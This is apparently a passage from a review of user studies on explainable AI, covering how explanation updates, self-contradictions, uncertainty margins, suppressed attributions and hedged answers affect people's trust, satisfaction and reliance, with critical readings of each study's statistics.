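Wang and Yin repeated the experiment with loan applications because few people have firm views about mushroom gills. In a pilot survey, 184 workers judged which facts help to predict default. They considered the loan amount, income and credit score most relevant. They considered the applicant's state, the month of the loan and the month the applicant opened a first credit account least relevant.

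The researchers then ran two versions of the experiment. In one, with 394 valid participants, the old model's reasons looked senseless. For example, it predicted that an applicant would repay because the applicant lived in California and had opened a first credit account in August. The update replaced such reasons with sensible ones like income. In the other version, with 412 valid participants, the update replaced sensible reasons with senseless ones. The table compares the largest change in explanations with no change, in standard deviations with 95% intervals.

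| Outcome | Reasons became more sensible | Reasons became less sensible |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, everyone | +0.38 (0.12 to 0.63) | −0.39 (−0.60 to −0.17) |
| Stated trust, everyone | +0.27 (−0.004 to 0.53) | −0.20 (−0.41 to 0.02) |
| Satisfaction, people who had learned the old model | +0.69 (0.22 to 1.14) | −0.61 (−0.98 to −0.20) |
| Stated trust, people who had learned the old model | +0.52 (0.07 to 0.97) | −0.52 (−0.90 to −0.10) |
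| Reliance | No reliable change | No reliable change |

Both updates replaced nearly all the features in the explanations, yet satisfaction rose in one version and fell in the other. If the effect on satisfaction is the sum of a reaction to change, which is the same in both versions, and a reaction to fit with prior beliefs, which is equal and opposite, the two results give a rough estimate of each. The reaction to change is the average of +0.38 and −0.39, which is almost exactly zero, and the reaction to fit is about 0.38. Given the width of the intervals, the reaction to change probably lies within 0.17 standard deviations of zero. The assumption that the reactions to fit are equal and opposite looks reasonable because, among people who had learned the old model, perceived fit rose by 0.75 standard deviations in one version and fell by 0.70 in the other.

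In the path analysis for the loan experiments, how well the reasons fitted people's knowledge also played a larger role in trust and satisfaction than perceived accuracy did. People who thought the new reasons fitted their knowledge less well also thought the model had become less accurate, but a better fit did little to raise perceived accuracy. Wang and Yin suspect that people expect a model to use sensible features and are shocked only when it doesn't.

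Wang and Yin made the changes unusually obvious, and argue that subtler changes in real systems are therefore unlikely to affect reliance. That may go too far, because an announced update gave participants an innocent reason for the change. A clerk who sees a different explanation of Ana's risk every time the screen reloads has no such reason, and might start ignoring the model. The predictions also stayed the same, whereas real updates often change both predictions and explanations.

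To help users judge an update, Wang and Yin recommend highlighting what changed in the explanations and why. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) tested a related idea by showing examples of an AI agent's new behaviour to people who had given it feedback. Some saw the situation they had given feedback on, some saw situations chosen for a salient contrast, and others saw random ones. Satisfaction with the explanations was similar in the three groups (4.98, 4.90 and 4.61), but people shown the contrasts were the most willing to let the agent act for them. This difference in behaviour did not show up in the satisfaction ratings, whereas in the loan experiments the ratings changed and behaviour did not.

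### Unstable charts and a doubtful measure of trust

*Impact of Fidelity and Robustness of Machine Learning Explanations on User Trust*, by Wang, Zhou and colleagues at the University of Technology Sydney, tested the stability of explanations across similar inputs. The 30 participants, recruited through the researchers' social networks, used LIME charts to help them predict students' grades. In the robustness tasks, they saw a student's record and then two slightly altered versions, each with an updated chart. The bars barely moved in one condition and fluctuated widely in the other. The researchers simulated the fluctuations, so the charts do not show how unstable LIME is in practice.

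Stated trust did not differ significantly between steady and unstable charts. A second measure, which Wang and colleagues call behaviour-based trust, was significantly higher with steady charts (t = 3.84). But this measure is the share of "appropriate decisions" a participant made, which is closer to performance than to trust. Someone who completely trusted a misleading chart would score low. Participants may have scored higher with steady charts because those charts were easier to use. The result still suggests that unstable explanations can lead to worse decisions.

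The lack of an effect on stated trust is also weak evidence. Scores on the same questionnaire did not differ significantly between tasks with a chart and tasks with no explanation, even though one of its five items is about how well the system explains the reasons behind students' performance. The questionnaire could therefore easily have missed an effect of unstable explanations.

### Explanations that contradict themselves

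Users can sometimes spot an inconsistency in a written explanation without comparing it to a second one. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched 16 people think aloud while answering factual and mathematical questions with ChatGPT. Those who noticed inconsistencies often asked more questions to resolve them. One participant asked whether Tesla's first car came out before or after Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT said the car came out in 2008 but later changed the year to 2006, and the participant reached the right answer after three more rounds of questions.

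The researchers then ran an experiment with 308 people. Each answered eight difficult two-choice questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, half came with an explanation and half came with links to sources. Real AI systems had generated the material, and three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half.

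| Explanation given for a wrong answer | People who agreed with the answer | Rating of the justification (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 83.3% | 5.59 |
| Self-contradictory | 69.7% | 5.13 |
| None | about 73% | about 3.4 |

Self-contradictory explanations were about as persuasive as no explanation. Even so, seven in ten people accepted the wrong answer, and they rated a self-contradictory explanation much higher than an answer with no explanation.

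Kim and colleagues did not insert the contradictions themselves, so something else about those three questions may have made people more doubtful. A bigger limitation is that all three contradictions revealed the right answer. One explanation included the claim that skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, but then gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs, so a careful reader could take the answer from the text. A contradiction that showed only that something was wrong might help less.

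The experiment also can't show whether contradictions would make people reject right answers, because none of the explanations for right answers contained one. This matters if the AI is usually right. Suppose it answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and contradictions appear in 25% of the explanations for wrong answers, as they did here, and in 5% of the explanations for right ones. Users would see 25 contradictions with wrong answers and 45 with right ones. If a contradiction lowered agreement equally in both cases, contradictions would make users reject more right answers than wrong ones.

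Kim and colleagues also used whether participants had a follow-up question as a partial measure of satisfaction, since those without one chose an option saying they were satisfied. When Theta gave no links, adding an explanation cut the share of people with a follow-up question from 71% to 28% for right answers and from 65% to 28% for wrong ones. People who saw an explanation were therefore about equally satisfied with right and wrong answers.

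### Several answers that disagree

A language model can give different answers to the same question, and a system could show users more than one. In *One vs. Many*, an experiment with 252 people, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Each participant read one, two or three AI-written passages. Some correctly named the United Kingdom and others named Germany.

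Conflicting passages lowered people's rating of the AI's ability by 0.16 standard deviations (95% interval 0.09 to 0.23). One participant wrote, "You can't trust it to give you a real answer." Conflict also seems to have made people less willing to follow the AI. Of the 42 people who first gave a different answer and then read two or three passages that agreed with each other, 40 switched to the AI's answer. When three passages split two to one, only 38 of 54 people switched to the majority answer. Some of the others may have kept their original answer because the third passage supported it.

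Lee and colleagues also conclude that conflict improved comprehension, by 0.13 standard deviations overall. The improvement appeared with two passages but not with three, perhaps because three took too much effort to compare. This evidence is weaker than that on perceived ability. Average comprehension was about the same with and without conflict, and the benefit appeared only after a regression adjusted for other factors, including the share of passages that were correct. Passages conflict exactly when some are correct and others are not, so a regression cannot cleanly separate the effect of conflict from the effect of that share. The main comprehension question also counted only the true answer as correct, so someone who read a wrong passage and understood it perfectly would have been marked wrong.

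Both earlier experiments involved conflicting facts, whereas *User Perception of Response Inconsistency and Trust in AI-Assisted Learning* (Srinivasaprasad, Kanbur and Duffy, 2026) varied only the style and clarity of a chatbot's help. The researchers gave 31 graduate students verbal reasoning questions and secretly sent the chatbot's replies themselves. The replies were short and well organised, very long, badly ordered, or vague. Students who noticed more inconsistency reported more damage to their trust (rank correlation 0.62), but noticing it had almost no correlation with how many questions they got right (0.07).

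The wording of the trust question probably explains part of the first correlation. Students had to say whether inconsistencies in the responses had affected their trust, and those who noticed none had little reason to say yes. With only 31 people, the true value of the second correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.4.

### Which ratings predict satisfaction

A survey of about 200 people seems at first to show that consistency hardly matters. In *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2024) had people rate 30 counterfactual explanations for overall satisfaction and seven other qualities. Counterfactual explanations describe what would have to be different for the outcome to change. One of the 30 told a 31-year-old woman with a high-school education and a part-time job that she would need a bachelor's degree to earn an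 above-average salary.

A follow-up paper, *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025), predicted satisfaction from ratings by 196 of these people. The table shows how much satisfaction, on a six-point scale, changes with each extra point on a quality when the others stay the same.

| Quality | With all seven qualities | Without trust and feasibility |
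|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.36 | – |
| Feasibility | 0.36 | – |
| Completeness | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Consistency | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| Variation in satisfaction explained | 76% | 58% |

In the survey, trust meant believing that the suggested changes would bring about the desired outcome, so it concerned the advice rather than the system. Consistency meant that the parts of one explanation did not contradict each other, not that explanations stayed stable over time. The satisfaction item, "This scenario effectively explains how to reach a different outcome," is close to the definition of trust, so some of the correlation between satisfaction and trust comes from the wording.

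Contradictions may still matter despite the small figure for consistency. The researchers created inconsistent explanations by changing related features, such as hours studied and average grade, in conflicting directions. Advice to study less and get better grades is hard to believe because it is inconsistent. If the contradiction lowers trust, and lower trust reduces satisfaction, a regression that includes trust will show only a small effect for consistency. The rise from 0.07 to 0.32 fits this account, but it would also occur if people formed an overall opinion of each explanation and rated it similarly on every scale. The ratings were in fact strongly correlated. An experiment that varied consistency separately from the other qualities could distinguish the two accounts.

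### Consistent with what?

Much of the apparent disagreement between these studies comes from the word "consistent", which can describe an explanation that agrees with a user's beliefs, one that doesn't contradict itself, or explanations that agree with each other over time.

Retraining a model can make its explanations inconsistent over time. For example, Ana's chart might have listed debt first last month and list income first now, although nothing about her has changed. The loan experiments suggest that such a change has little effect on satisfaction if the new reasons fit the clerk's beliefs as well as the old ones did.

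A single explanation can contradict itself, for example by naming debt as the main reason and then giving a larger figure for credit score. This can happen even when the prediction is not uncertain, because a language model can write a muddled justification for an answer it would give every time.

Whether an explanation fits a user's beliefs depends on the user. If Ana's chart gives the most weight to the month in which she opened her first account, most clerks will object, even if every retrained model produces the same chart. But a very unstable chart may satisfy them all. If retraining moves importance from debt to credit score, a clerk might be happy with either chart, because both factors look like good reasons for a bank to worry. Wang and Yin's loan experiments did not test this kind of change, because their updates replaced sensible reasons with senseless ones or the reverse. If users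 respond mainly to whether an explanation fits their beliefs, this common kind of instability may not affect their satisfaction.

### When lower satisfaction is the right response

A clerk should be less satisfied with an explanation that contradicts itself, because at least one of its statements is false. The drop in satisfaction should depend on what the false statement affects. If it affects only a side detail, the prediction may still be sound.

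When equally accurate models give different reasons, how the clerk should respond depends on what they want from the chart. Each chart may faithfully describe the model that produced it. But if one model points to Ana's debt and another to her income, neither chart is a firm basis for telling her how to lower her risk. A clerk who wants to give that advice is right to be less satisfied, even if both models predict the same 30%.

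If the explanation clashes with the clerk's beliefs, it matters whether the model or the clerk is right. The model may rely on the month of Ana's first account because of a quirk in the training data, in which case the clerk's displeasure is a useful warning, even if the predictions have been accurate so far. But the model may have found a real pattern that people in the bank don't know about. Wang and Yin warn that users could then wrongly lose trust in a better model. The clerk can't tell which is the case from the chart alone, but the bank can check whether the pattern holds for applicants the model has not seen.

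Higher satisfaction can be just as mistaken. In the loan experiment where the reasons became more sensible, satisfaction rose by 0.38 standard deviations, even though the updated models made the same predictions, and so were no more accurate, on every application participants saw. Participants may still have been right to expect a model that uses income to work better on future applicants than one that uses the month of an applicant's first account.

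## Does showing how certain an explanation is change trust?

In the experiments on inconsistent explanations, people had to spot the inconsistency themselves. A system could instead show them the uncertainty. It could put a margin on each bar of Ana's chart, such as debt +11 ± 7 points, to show how far off the attribution might be. Or it could leave the chart unchanged and add "certainty: low" beside the 30% to show how certain the prediction is. A prediction can have high certainty even when the reasons given for it are unstable, so a clerk can't work out the margins from the certainty label.

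Few researchers have tested uncertainty margins on users. In their 2024 review, *Uncertainty in XAI*, Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann noted a lack of studies in which people see how uncertain an explanation is. Two years later, Förster and colleagues still described uncertainty-aware explanations as in their infancy. In the main experiment, from 2021, margins alone did not change average trust. Trust rose when the system shrank the uncertain bars, which may have reassured people more than it informed them.

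### Margins on the bars

Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021), in *Show or Suppress?*, studied uncertainty from imprecise measurements. A laboratory might report that a wine contains 10% alcohol when the true figure could be anywhere from 9% to 11%. Their Show method draws many values from this range, recomputes the attribution score for each and reports the spread. In LIME, for example, a feature's score is its weight times its value, so a weight of 2 and a value of 10 ± 1 give a score of 20 ± 2.

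The researchers first drew the spread as violin plots, which show the distribution as a shape that is widest at the most likely values. In a pilot, many online workers struggled to learn to read these plots, so the final version used a ± number instead, giving a range with a 90% chance of containing the true value.

These margins cover only measurement error. If the bank measured all of Ana's features perfectly, her margins would be zero, even if retrained models gave completely different results for her. People might react differently to margins that reflect variation between models.

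### Shrinking the uncertain bars

Some people dislike uncertainty and prefer to reduce or ignore it. Wang and colleagues designed a second method for them, Suppress, which makes the explanation depend less on doubtful measurements. LIME normally chooses the weights $w$ that best match the model $f$ on random variants $\tilde x$ of the input. Suppress adds a penalty:

$$\sum_{\tilde x} c(\tilde x)\big(f(\tilde x) - w^\top \tilde x\big)^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_i \sigma_i^2 w_i^2$$

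Here $c(\tilde x)$ gives closer variants more influence, $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the measurement error in feature $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A perfectly measured feature has no penalty. If the features vary independently around zero with variance $v$ and the closeness weights add up to 1, the penalty reduces a feature's weight from $a$ to $a v/(v+\lambda\sigma^2)$, so it halves the weight when $\lambda\sigma^2$ equals $v$. If other features carry some of the same information as the uncertain one, some of its weight shifts to them.

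In one wine from the study, the measurements of alcohol and vinegar taint were uncertain:

| Feature | Original bar | Suppressed bar |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol (uncertain) | +2.5 | +1.3 |
| Vinegar taint (uncertain) | −1.2 | −0.5 |
| Sulphites | +0.9 | +1.4 |
| Sulphates | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| pH | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Sum | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Another version of Suppress adds a similar penalty to a neural network's training loss, so the network learns to rely less on poorly measured features. This penalty uses Integrated Gradients scores instead of LIME's weights because the scores must be differentiable with respect to the network's weights.

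In simulations, the two versions produced similar charts, more than five times closer to each other than to the original charts. But penalising the model can make its predictions more robust, while penalising only the explanation doesn't change how sensitive the model is to the doubtful measurements. The user experiment tested only the version that changes the explanation, so that everyone would use the same model.

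### The wine experiment

Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk played quality inspectors at a winery. For each wine, they saw five chemical measurements and a predicted quality score from 0 to 100, with a margin. They gave their own score and margin, and accepted the wine if they scored it above 50. Of the 270 people who started, 147 passed a screening quiz and finished, and the analysis covers 131. Each of them judged 15 wines with one version of the system and 15 with another. The five versions had no explanation, an ordinary chart, Show, Suppress, or both Show and Suppress. People could hover the mouse over a suppressed chart to see the original.

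The table gives the averages for the four versions that included a chart. A dash means no significant difference from the ordinary chart. A rating of 1 means "slightly agree" and 2 means "agree".

| Measure | Ordinary chart | Show | Suppress | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system's score | 1.35 | – | 1.92 | 1.87 |
| Helpfulness | 1.86 | – | 2.26 | 2.30 |
| Confidence in own decisions | 1.22 | – | 1.74 | – |
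| Correct decisions out of 15 | 12.6 | – | 13.9 | – |
| Seconds per wine | 15.3 | 18.3 | – | – |

Margins on the original bars made people about 20% slower and had no measurable benefit. Because Wang and colleagues made many comparisons, they treated differences with a p-value above 0.01 as not significant, so they could have missed a small effect.

The researchers measured decision quality by how close people's scores came to the true ones. People scored more accurately with any chart than with none. Their scores were off by an average of 8.1 points with Show, 7.2 with Suppress and 7.3 with both. None of the three differed significantly from the ordinary chart, so the benefit of suppression is clearer for trust than for accuracy.

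### Why average trust stayed level

Wang and colleagues also interviewed 12 people from a university as they used the system, and some of them reacted to the margins in opposite ways. One trusted the system more because the margins showed her how much each bar could change. They also helped her understand where the "± 1.9" on the total score came from, since she had assumed it was a random estimate. Another found the margins helpful but said they meant he "can't fully trust the machine".

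The second reaction may come partly from counting the same uncertainty twice. The margins on the bars break down the margin on the total, but this participant took them as extra uncertainty and widened his own margin. The way margins combine isn't obvious either. When errors are independent, the squares of the margins add up, so margins of 1.6 and 1.0 on two bars give a total margin of 1.9, not the 2.6 you get by adding them.

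Margins can also give people room to keep their own opinion. One participant thought that a wine's low vinegar taint should raise its score, but the chart gave it −0.1 ± 1.0. Because the margin meant that the true value could be positive, she became more assertive and raised her estimate of the wine's score by a full point.

In the main experiment, people's reactions depended on how well they tolerate uncertainty, as measured by three survey questions. When the chart showed margins, more tolerant people gave scores that differed from the system's by 2.1 points on average, compared with 3.6 points for less tolerant people. The two groups differed in how much they relied on the system and in their confidence, but not in their trust ratings. Average trust may have stayed level because opposite reactions cancelled out, as the interviews suggest, or because most people's trust did not change.

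The split also comes from an exploratory analysis of small groups. Each of the 131 people used two of the five versions, so only about 26 on each side of the split would have used Show.

With the ordinary chart, people less tolerant of uncertainty rated their confidence at 0.64, compared with 1.81 for more tolerant people. With Suppress, the less tolerant group's rating was 1.86, so suppression seems to have helped this group most.

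### Does suppression inform people or only reassure them?

The best argument for suppression is that sensible people also give less weight to unreliable evidence. Wang and colleagues designed suppression to keep an explanation close to what the model would predict from the true measurement, even when the recorded measurement is noisy. In their simulations, it often did this better than the ordinary explanation, especially where the ordinary one had fitted the model poorly. But the model itself doesn't discount the noisy measurement, so a chart can meet this goal and still misrepresent how the model reached its prediction.

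Suppression seems to have reassured participants. With the ordinary chart, the margins they gave for their own scores were 1.21 times as wide as the system's original margin, compared with 0.97 times as wide when Suppress was used. Participants were more certain with Suppress even though the measurements were just as noisy and the model just as sensitive to them.

Some of the interviewees misunderstood what suppression does. One trusted the system more because she thought suppression would "eliminate the uncertainty" in the measurements. Another no longer felt a need to pay attention to the input uncertainty because she assumed the system had already accounted for it. A third interviewee was more sceptical, pointing out that the alcohol reading was still far from that of a good wine after suppression had cut the alcohol bar from −6.1 to −0.1.

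Suppose Ana reported her income herself and the bank hasn't checked it. If the chart shows a long income bar with a wide margin, the clerk can see that asking for a payslip might change the decision. Suppression shortens that bar, so the payslip seems less important, even though the model still uses the unverified figure.

The gain in correct decisions is also weak evidence that people were better informed, because the system's prediction was on the right side of the cut-off for all 30 wines. Anything that made people follow the system more would have improved their results. Their decisions agreed with the system 84% of the time with the ordinary chart and 93% with Suppress. If they had followed wrong predictions just as often, the gain of 1.3 correct decisions out of 15 would fall to about 0.6 with a system that is right 75% of the time, and to zero with one that is right half the time.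 The wines' scores were only about two points from the cut-off on average, so a real system would probably get many of them wrong. Wang and colleagues expect suppression to increase trust in wrong predictions.

Part of the rise in trust could come from the order of the questions. Before rating the system, participants learned how many wines they had judged correctly, and those using Suppress had usually scored better.

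Wang and colleagues recommend showing the original chart as the main explanation and the suppressed one as a supplement, and perhaps letting users choose how strong the suppression is. Training the model with the penalty would fix the mismatch more directly, because a shorter income bar would then mean that the model relies less on income. It is unclear whether users would trust such a system as much.

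### An explanation beside the certainty of the prediction

*Fostering Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration through Explainable AI and Uncertainty Quantification* (Schauer and Schnurr, 2025) tested the other design on a task much like the clerk's. Participants classified people's credit scores as poor, standard or good, using six facts such as income and outstanding debt. One group saw only the AI's recommendation. The others also saw a SHAP chart, a certainty score from Monte Carlo dropout, or both.

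Only the combination significantly improved the accuracy of people's decisions and their trust in the AI. It also had positive spillover effects, which probably means that people made better decisions afterwards without help. In Schauer and Schnurr's preregistered plan, people worked alone, then with the AI, then alone again, and finally chose whether to hand the last six cases over to the AI completely.

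The plan called for 600 people, 150 in each group, to detect an effect of 0.25 standard deviations with 80% power. At the planned 10% significance level, a simple comparison of two groups is significant if they differ by at least about 0.19 standard deviations. By the usual formula, 150 people per group are enough to reach the planned power only if the test is one-sided. The more common two-sided test at the 5% level would need about 250 per group.

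Schauer and Schnurr describe the combination as synergistic, but the pattern of significant results doesn't establish this. Suppose that explanations and certainty scores each raise trust by 0.15 standard deviations on their own, and by 0.30 together. The two effects simply add up, so there is no synergy, yet only the combination would pass the 0.19 threshold for significance. To show synergy, researchers must test whether the combined effect is larger than the sum of the separate ones. With 150 people per group, this test could reliably detect only a large synergy, of about 0.4 standard deviations.

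The AI was right about 71% of the time, which makes this a more realistic test than the wine experiment. People who were right less often than that on their own could improve by following the AI more in every case, so higher accuracy doesn't show that they learned when to trust it. If they had learned this, they would agree with the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong. The plan suited this check because it balanced cases with high and low certainty.

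### Explanations can be persuasive when the AI is wrong

The style of explanation may matter as much as the certainty score. In *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions* (2023), Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues asked 659 people to identify handwritten digits and 665 to judge whether reviews were positive or negative. Everyone saw the AI's prediction, either alone or with one of three styles of explanation. Inductive explanations reason from examples, deductive ones apply a general rule, and abductive ones look for the most likely cause of the evidence.

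Cau and colleagues included cases in which the AI was certain or uncertain, and right or wrong. Participants didn't see a certainty score, but the researchers expected that the explanation might reveal the uncertainty. For example, if the AI compares an unclear digit with both fours and nines, a user might conclude that the digit could be either.

Inductive explanations were the most persuasive in both tasks and led people to follow the AI even when it was wrong. The effects of the other two styles depended on the task and on how uncertain the AI was. This suggests that the results for SHAP charts in the credit experiment might not hold for explanations based on examples, since a persuasive example could outweigh a low certainty score.

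People relied mainly on the digit or review itself and were usually overconfident in their decisions, especially about reviews. Someone who feels sure of what a review means may have little use for an explanation or a certainty score.

The experiment provides less evidence about epistemic uncertainty. Cau and colleagues measured it as the entropy of the predictions across dropout runs. In the formula used for Ana's prediction, the entropy of the average prediction is the total uncertainty, so their "uncertain" cases probably include some that were only ambiguous.

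### More trust in the model that looks more certain

A display can also show how certain a model is across a whole dataset. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, Newen and colleagues tested one such display, Unsupervised DeepView, with 196 people. It draws each image as a dot on a map, marks it as certain or uncertain, and shows a few examples of each. An image counts as uncertain if the model's prediction has low confidence or if a small manipulation of the image could easily make the prediction wrong.

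The 100 people in the visual group compared two models that recognise handwritten digits. Both had the same accuracy figures, but one had far fewer uncertain dots. People trusted that model more, rating it 2.91 compared with 3.51 for the other on a six-point scale where lower numbers mean more trust, a difference of 0.52 standard deviations.

Newen and colleagues interpret this as support for trust calibration, in which people match their trust to how trustworthy a system is. But we would expect the same result if people trusted whichever model looked more certain. A model that overstated its certainty would also have fewer uncertain dots, and the accuracy figures gave people no reason to prefer either model.

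The models also differed in whether the images marked as uncertain looked hard to read, so the number of dots wasn't the only clue. When asked what they based their decision on, 36 people named the number of certain or uncertain dots and 29 named the example images.

The other 96 people saw only accuracy figures. The two groups' ratings on the five-point Explanation Satisfaction Scale differed by 0.11 points, which was not significant (p = 0.248, 95% interval −0.08 to 0.29). The map affected which model people trusted but did not clearly make them more satisfied, perhaps because it took effort to understand. About 12% of those who saw it said they liked the visualisations, while 5% said the background colours confused them.

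The groups' answers to the trust questions were also similar (p = 0.933). The difference on the mistrust questions was not statistically significant at the 5% threshold the researchers had set (p = 0.070), although the paper reports it as significant and concludes that people mistrusted the map more. The 95% interval runs from −0.54 to 0.02 points on a seven-point scale, so the map may have increased mistrust, but the data don't establish that it did. The visual group also had more to read, which makes any difference between the groups harder to attribute to the display of uncertainty.

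### A pilot with five medical experts

A system can also explain what makes it uncertain, which may help users decide what to check. Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, give the example of a model that wrongly predicted lung cancer for a 71-year-old man. The prediction's uncertainty was 0.92, and 0.48 of that came from the yes-or-no feature "smoker". An oncologist responded that doctors need to know how much the man smokes. Here the explanation pointed to a specific question whose answer could improve the prediction, whereas suppression would have made the feature look less important.

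The researchers tried such explanations on five medical experts, who judged nine predictions about images of blood cells. For each one, they saw the prediction and its uncertainty score and reported how much they agreed. They then saw which parts of the image caused the uncertainty and reported whether this changed their confidence in the prediction.

Before seeing the explanations, the experts agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. The researchers conclude that uncertainty scores alone are not enough to prevent overreliance. But for half of these responses, the uncertainty score was low, which encouraged the experts to agree. The pilot also had no comparison without scores, so it can't show whether the scores reduced overreliance or increased it.

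The explanations tended to raise confidence in correct predictions and lower it in wrong predictions that had high uncertainty scores. Results were mixed for wrong predictions with low uncertainty scores. In four responses, experts became more confident in a wrong prediction because the explanation highlighted the same features they had found doubtful. The study had only five participants and no control group, so it justifies a larger experiment but does not yet show that the method works.

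## What does admitting low confidence cost before an error occurs?

A warning such as "I'm not sure, but" can stop a user from acting on a wrong answer. It can also make the user reject a right answer, spend time checking it needlessly, or decide that the system isn't worth using. These harms can occur before the user learns whether the answer was wrong, even if the warning later makes an error easier to forgive.

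### When a hedge pays off

Suppose a clerk asks an AI assistant 100 questions about lending rules, and 80 of the answers are right. The assistant hedges 25 of the 100. The clerk accepts the other 75 and checks the hedged ones. Each check takes three minutes and reveals the right answer, while acting on a wrong answer adds ten minutes of work. The table compares informative hedges, which fall more often on wrong answers than on right ones, with random hedges.

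| | Informative hedges | Random hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers with a hedge (out of 20) | 13 | 5 |
| Right answers with a hedge (out of 80) | 12 | 20 |
| Right answers after checking | 93 | 85 |
| Checks per error found | 1.9 | 5 |
| Time saved compared with accepting everything | 55 minutes | −25 minutes |

Checking a hedged answer is worthwhile if it takes less time than the error would waste, multiplied by the chance that the answer is wrong. With informative hedges that chance is 52%, so a check is worthwhile if it takes up to 5.2 minutes. With random hedges the chance is 20%, which lowers the limit to two minutes.

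Sometimes the clerk can't check a hedged answer and has to replace it with a guess. This helps only if the guesses are right more often than the hedged answers, which are right 48% of the time when the hedges are informative and 80% when they are random.

Hedges also become less useful as the AI gets more accurate. Suppose 95 of the 100 answers were right, and the assistant still hedged 65% of its wrong answers and 15% of its right ones. It would hedge about three wrong answers and 14 right ones. Fewer than one in five hedged answers would be wrong, and a three-minute check would no longer be worth making. In the experiments below, the AI was right only about 50% to 70% of the time, so hedging may look more useful there than it would be with a more accurate system.

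### First-person and impersonal hedges

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges added to AI answers at random, regardless of whether the answers were right. Its 404 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers attributed to a fictional AI search engine. The researchers took these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and four of the eight were wrong. In two of these groups, half the answers began with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but it seems") and the other saw impersonal ones ("It's not clear, but it seems").

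| | AI without hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI's answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Correct final answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Desire to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedges significantly changed all four measures compared with the AI without hedges, while impersonal hedges changed none significantly. But when Kim and colleagues compared the two wordings directly, only the desire to use the system differed significantly, so the evidence that impersonal hedges work less well is weaker than the comparisons with the unhedged AI suggest.

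First-person hedges made people less keen to use the system but barely changed how competent and honest they believed it was. That belief scored 3.86 with these hedges and 3.90 with no hedges. One participant found the system "very non-committal" and therefore hard to trust.

An exploratory analysis that separated the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong suggests why the wording might matter. Without hedges, people correctly answered 33.0% of the questions the AI got wrong. In the impersonal group, they correctly answered 48.0% of these questions when the AI's answer had a hedge and 32.8% when it didn't, so the hedge seems to have affected only the answer it was attached to. In the first-person group, the figures were 52.0% and 43.6%, so people were apparently more careful even with answers that had no hedge.

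Participants' explanations for the hedges fit this pattern. In the first-person group, 20.7% blamed the AI's own limitations, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group. People who saw impersonal hedges more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question. If "I'm not sure" makes people doubt the whole system, the phrase could protect them from errors that come without a warning, but it could also make them less keen to use the system. A chance difference between the groups could also explain some of this.

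When the AI was right, impersonal hedges reduced the share of correct final answers from 94.8% to 83.1%, and first-person hedges reduced it from 92.2% to 89.2%. When the AI was wrong, impersonal hedges raised the share by 15.2 percentage points and first-person hedges raised it by 8.4. Based on these figures, impersonal hedges improve overall accuracy only if more than about 43% of the hedged answers are wrong, and first-person hedges only if more than about 26% are.

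Half the answers in the experiment were wrong, so even random hedges helped. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time, random impersonal hedges would lower their accuracy on the hedged questions by about nine percentage points.

### Matching the words to the model's confidence

The probabilities a language model assigns to possible answers contain some information about whether it is right, so it can do better than hedging at random. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) tested whether wording could pass this information on to users. The 301 participants each read AI answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

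In the first experiment, people saw the models' ordinary explanations. In the second, different people saw explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The researchers measured how well people's estimates separated right answers from wrong ones using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

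| Source of the confidence estimate | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who saw ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| Users who saw wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |
| The model's internal confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |

Matching the wording closed between a third and two thirds of the gap between users and models. The informative hedges in the lending example have an AUC of 0.75 if ties count as half, so they distinguish errors from correct answers about as well as GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 did here.

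Participants saw the three levels of wording regardless of how confident the model was, so none of them used a system that matched its wording to its confidence. A summary by UC Irvine (2025), the researchers' university, nevertheless describes the wording as linked to the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated the match afterwards by keeping only the estimates for which the wording fit the model's confidence. They also chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the AUC for GPT-3.5 was 0.649, which reduces the gain from 0.105 to 0.060.

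Users who always saw matched wording might also learn that it was informative and give it more weight, in which case the simulation would understate the benefit.

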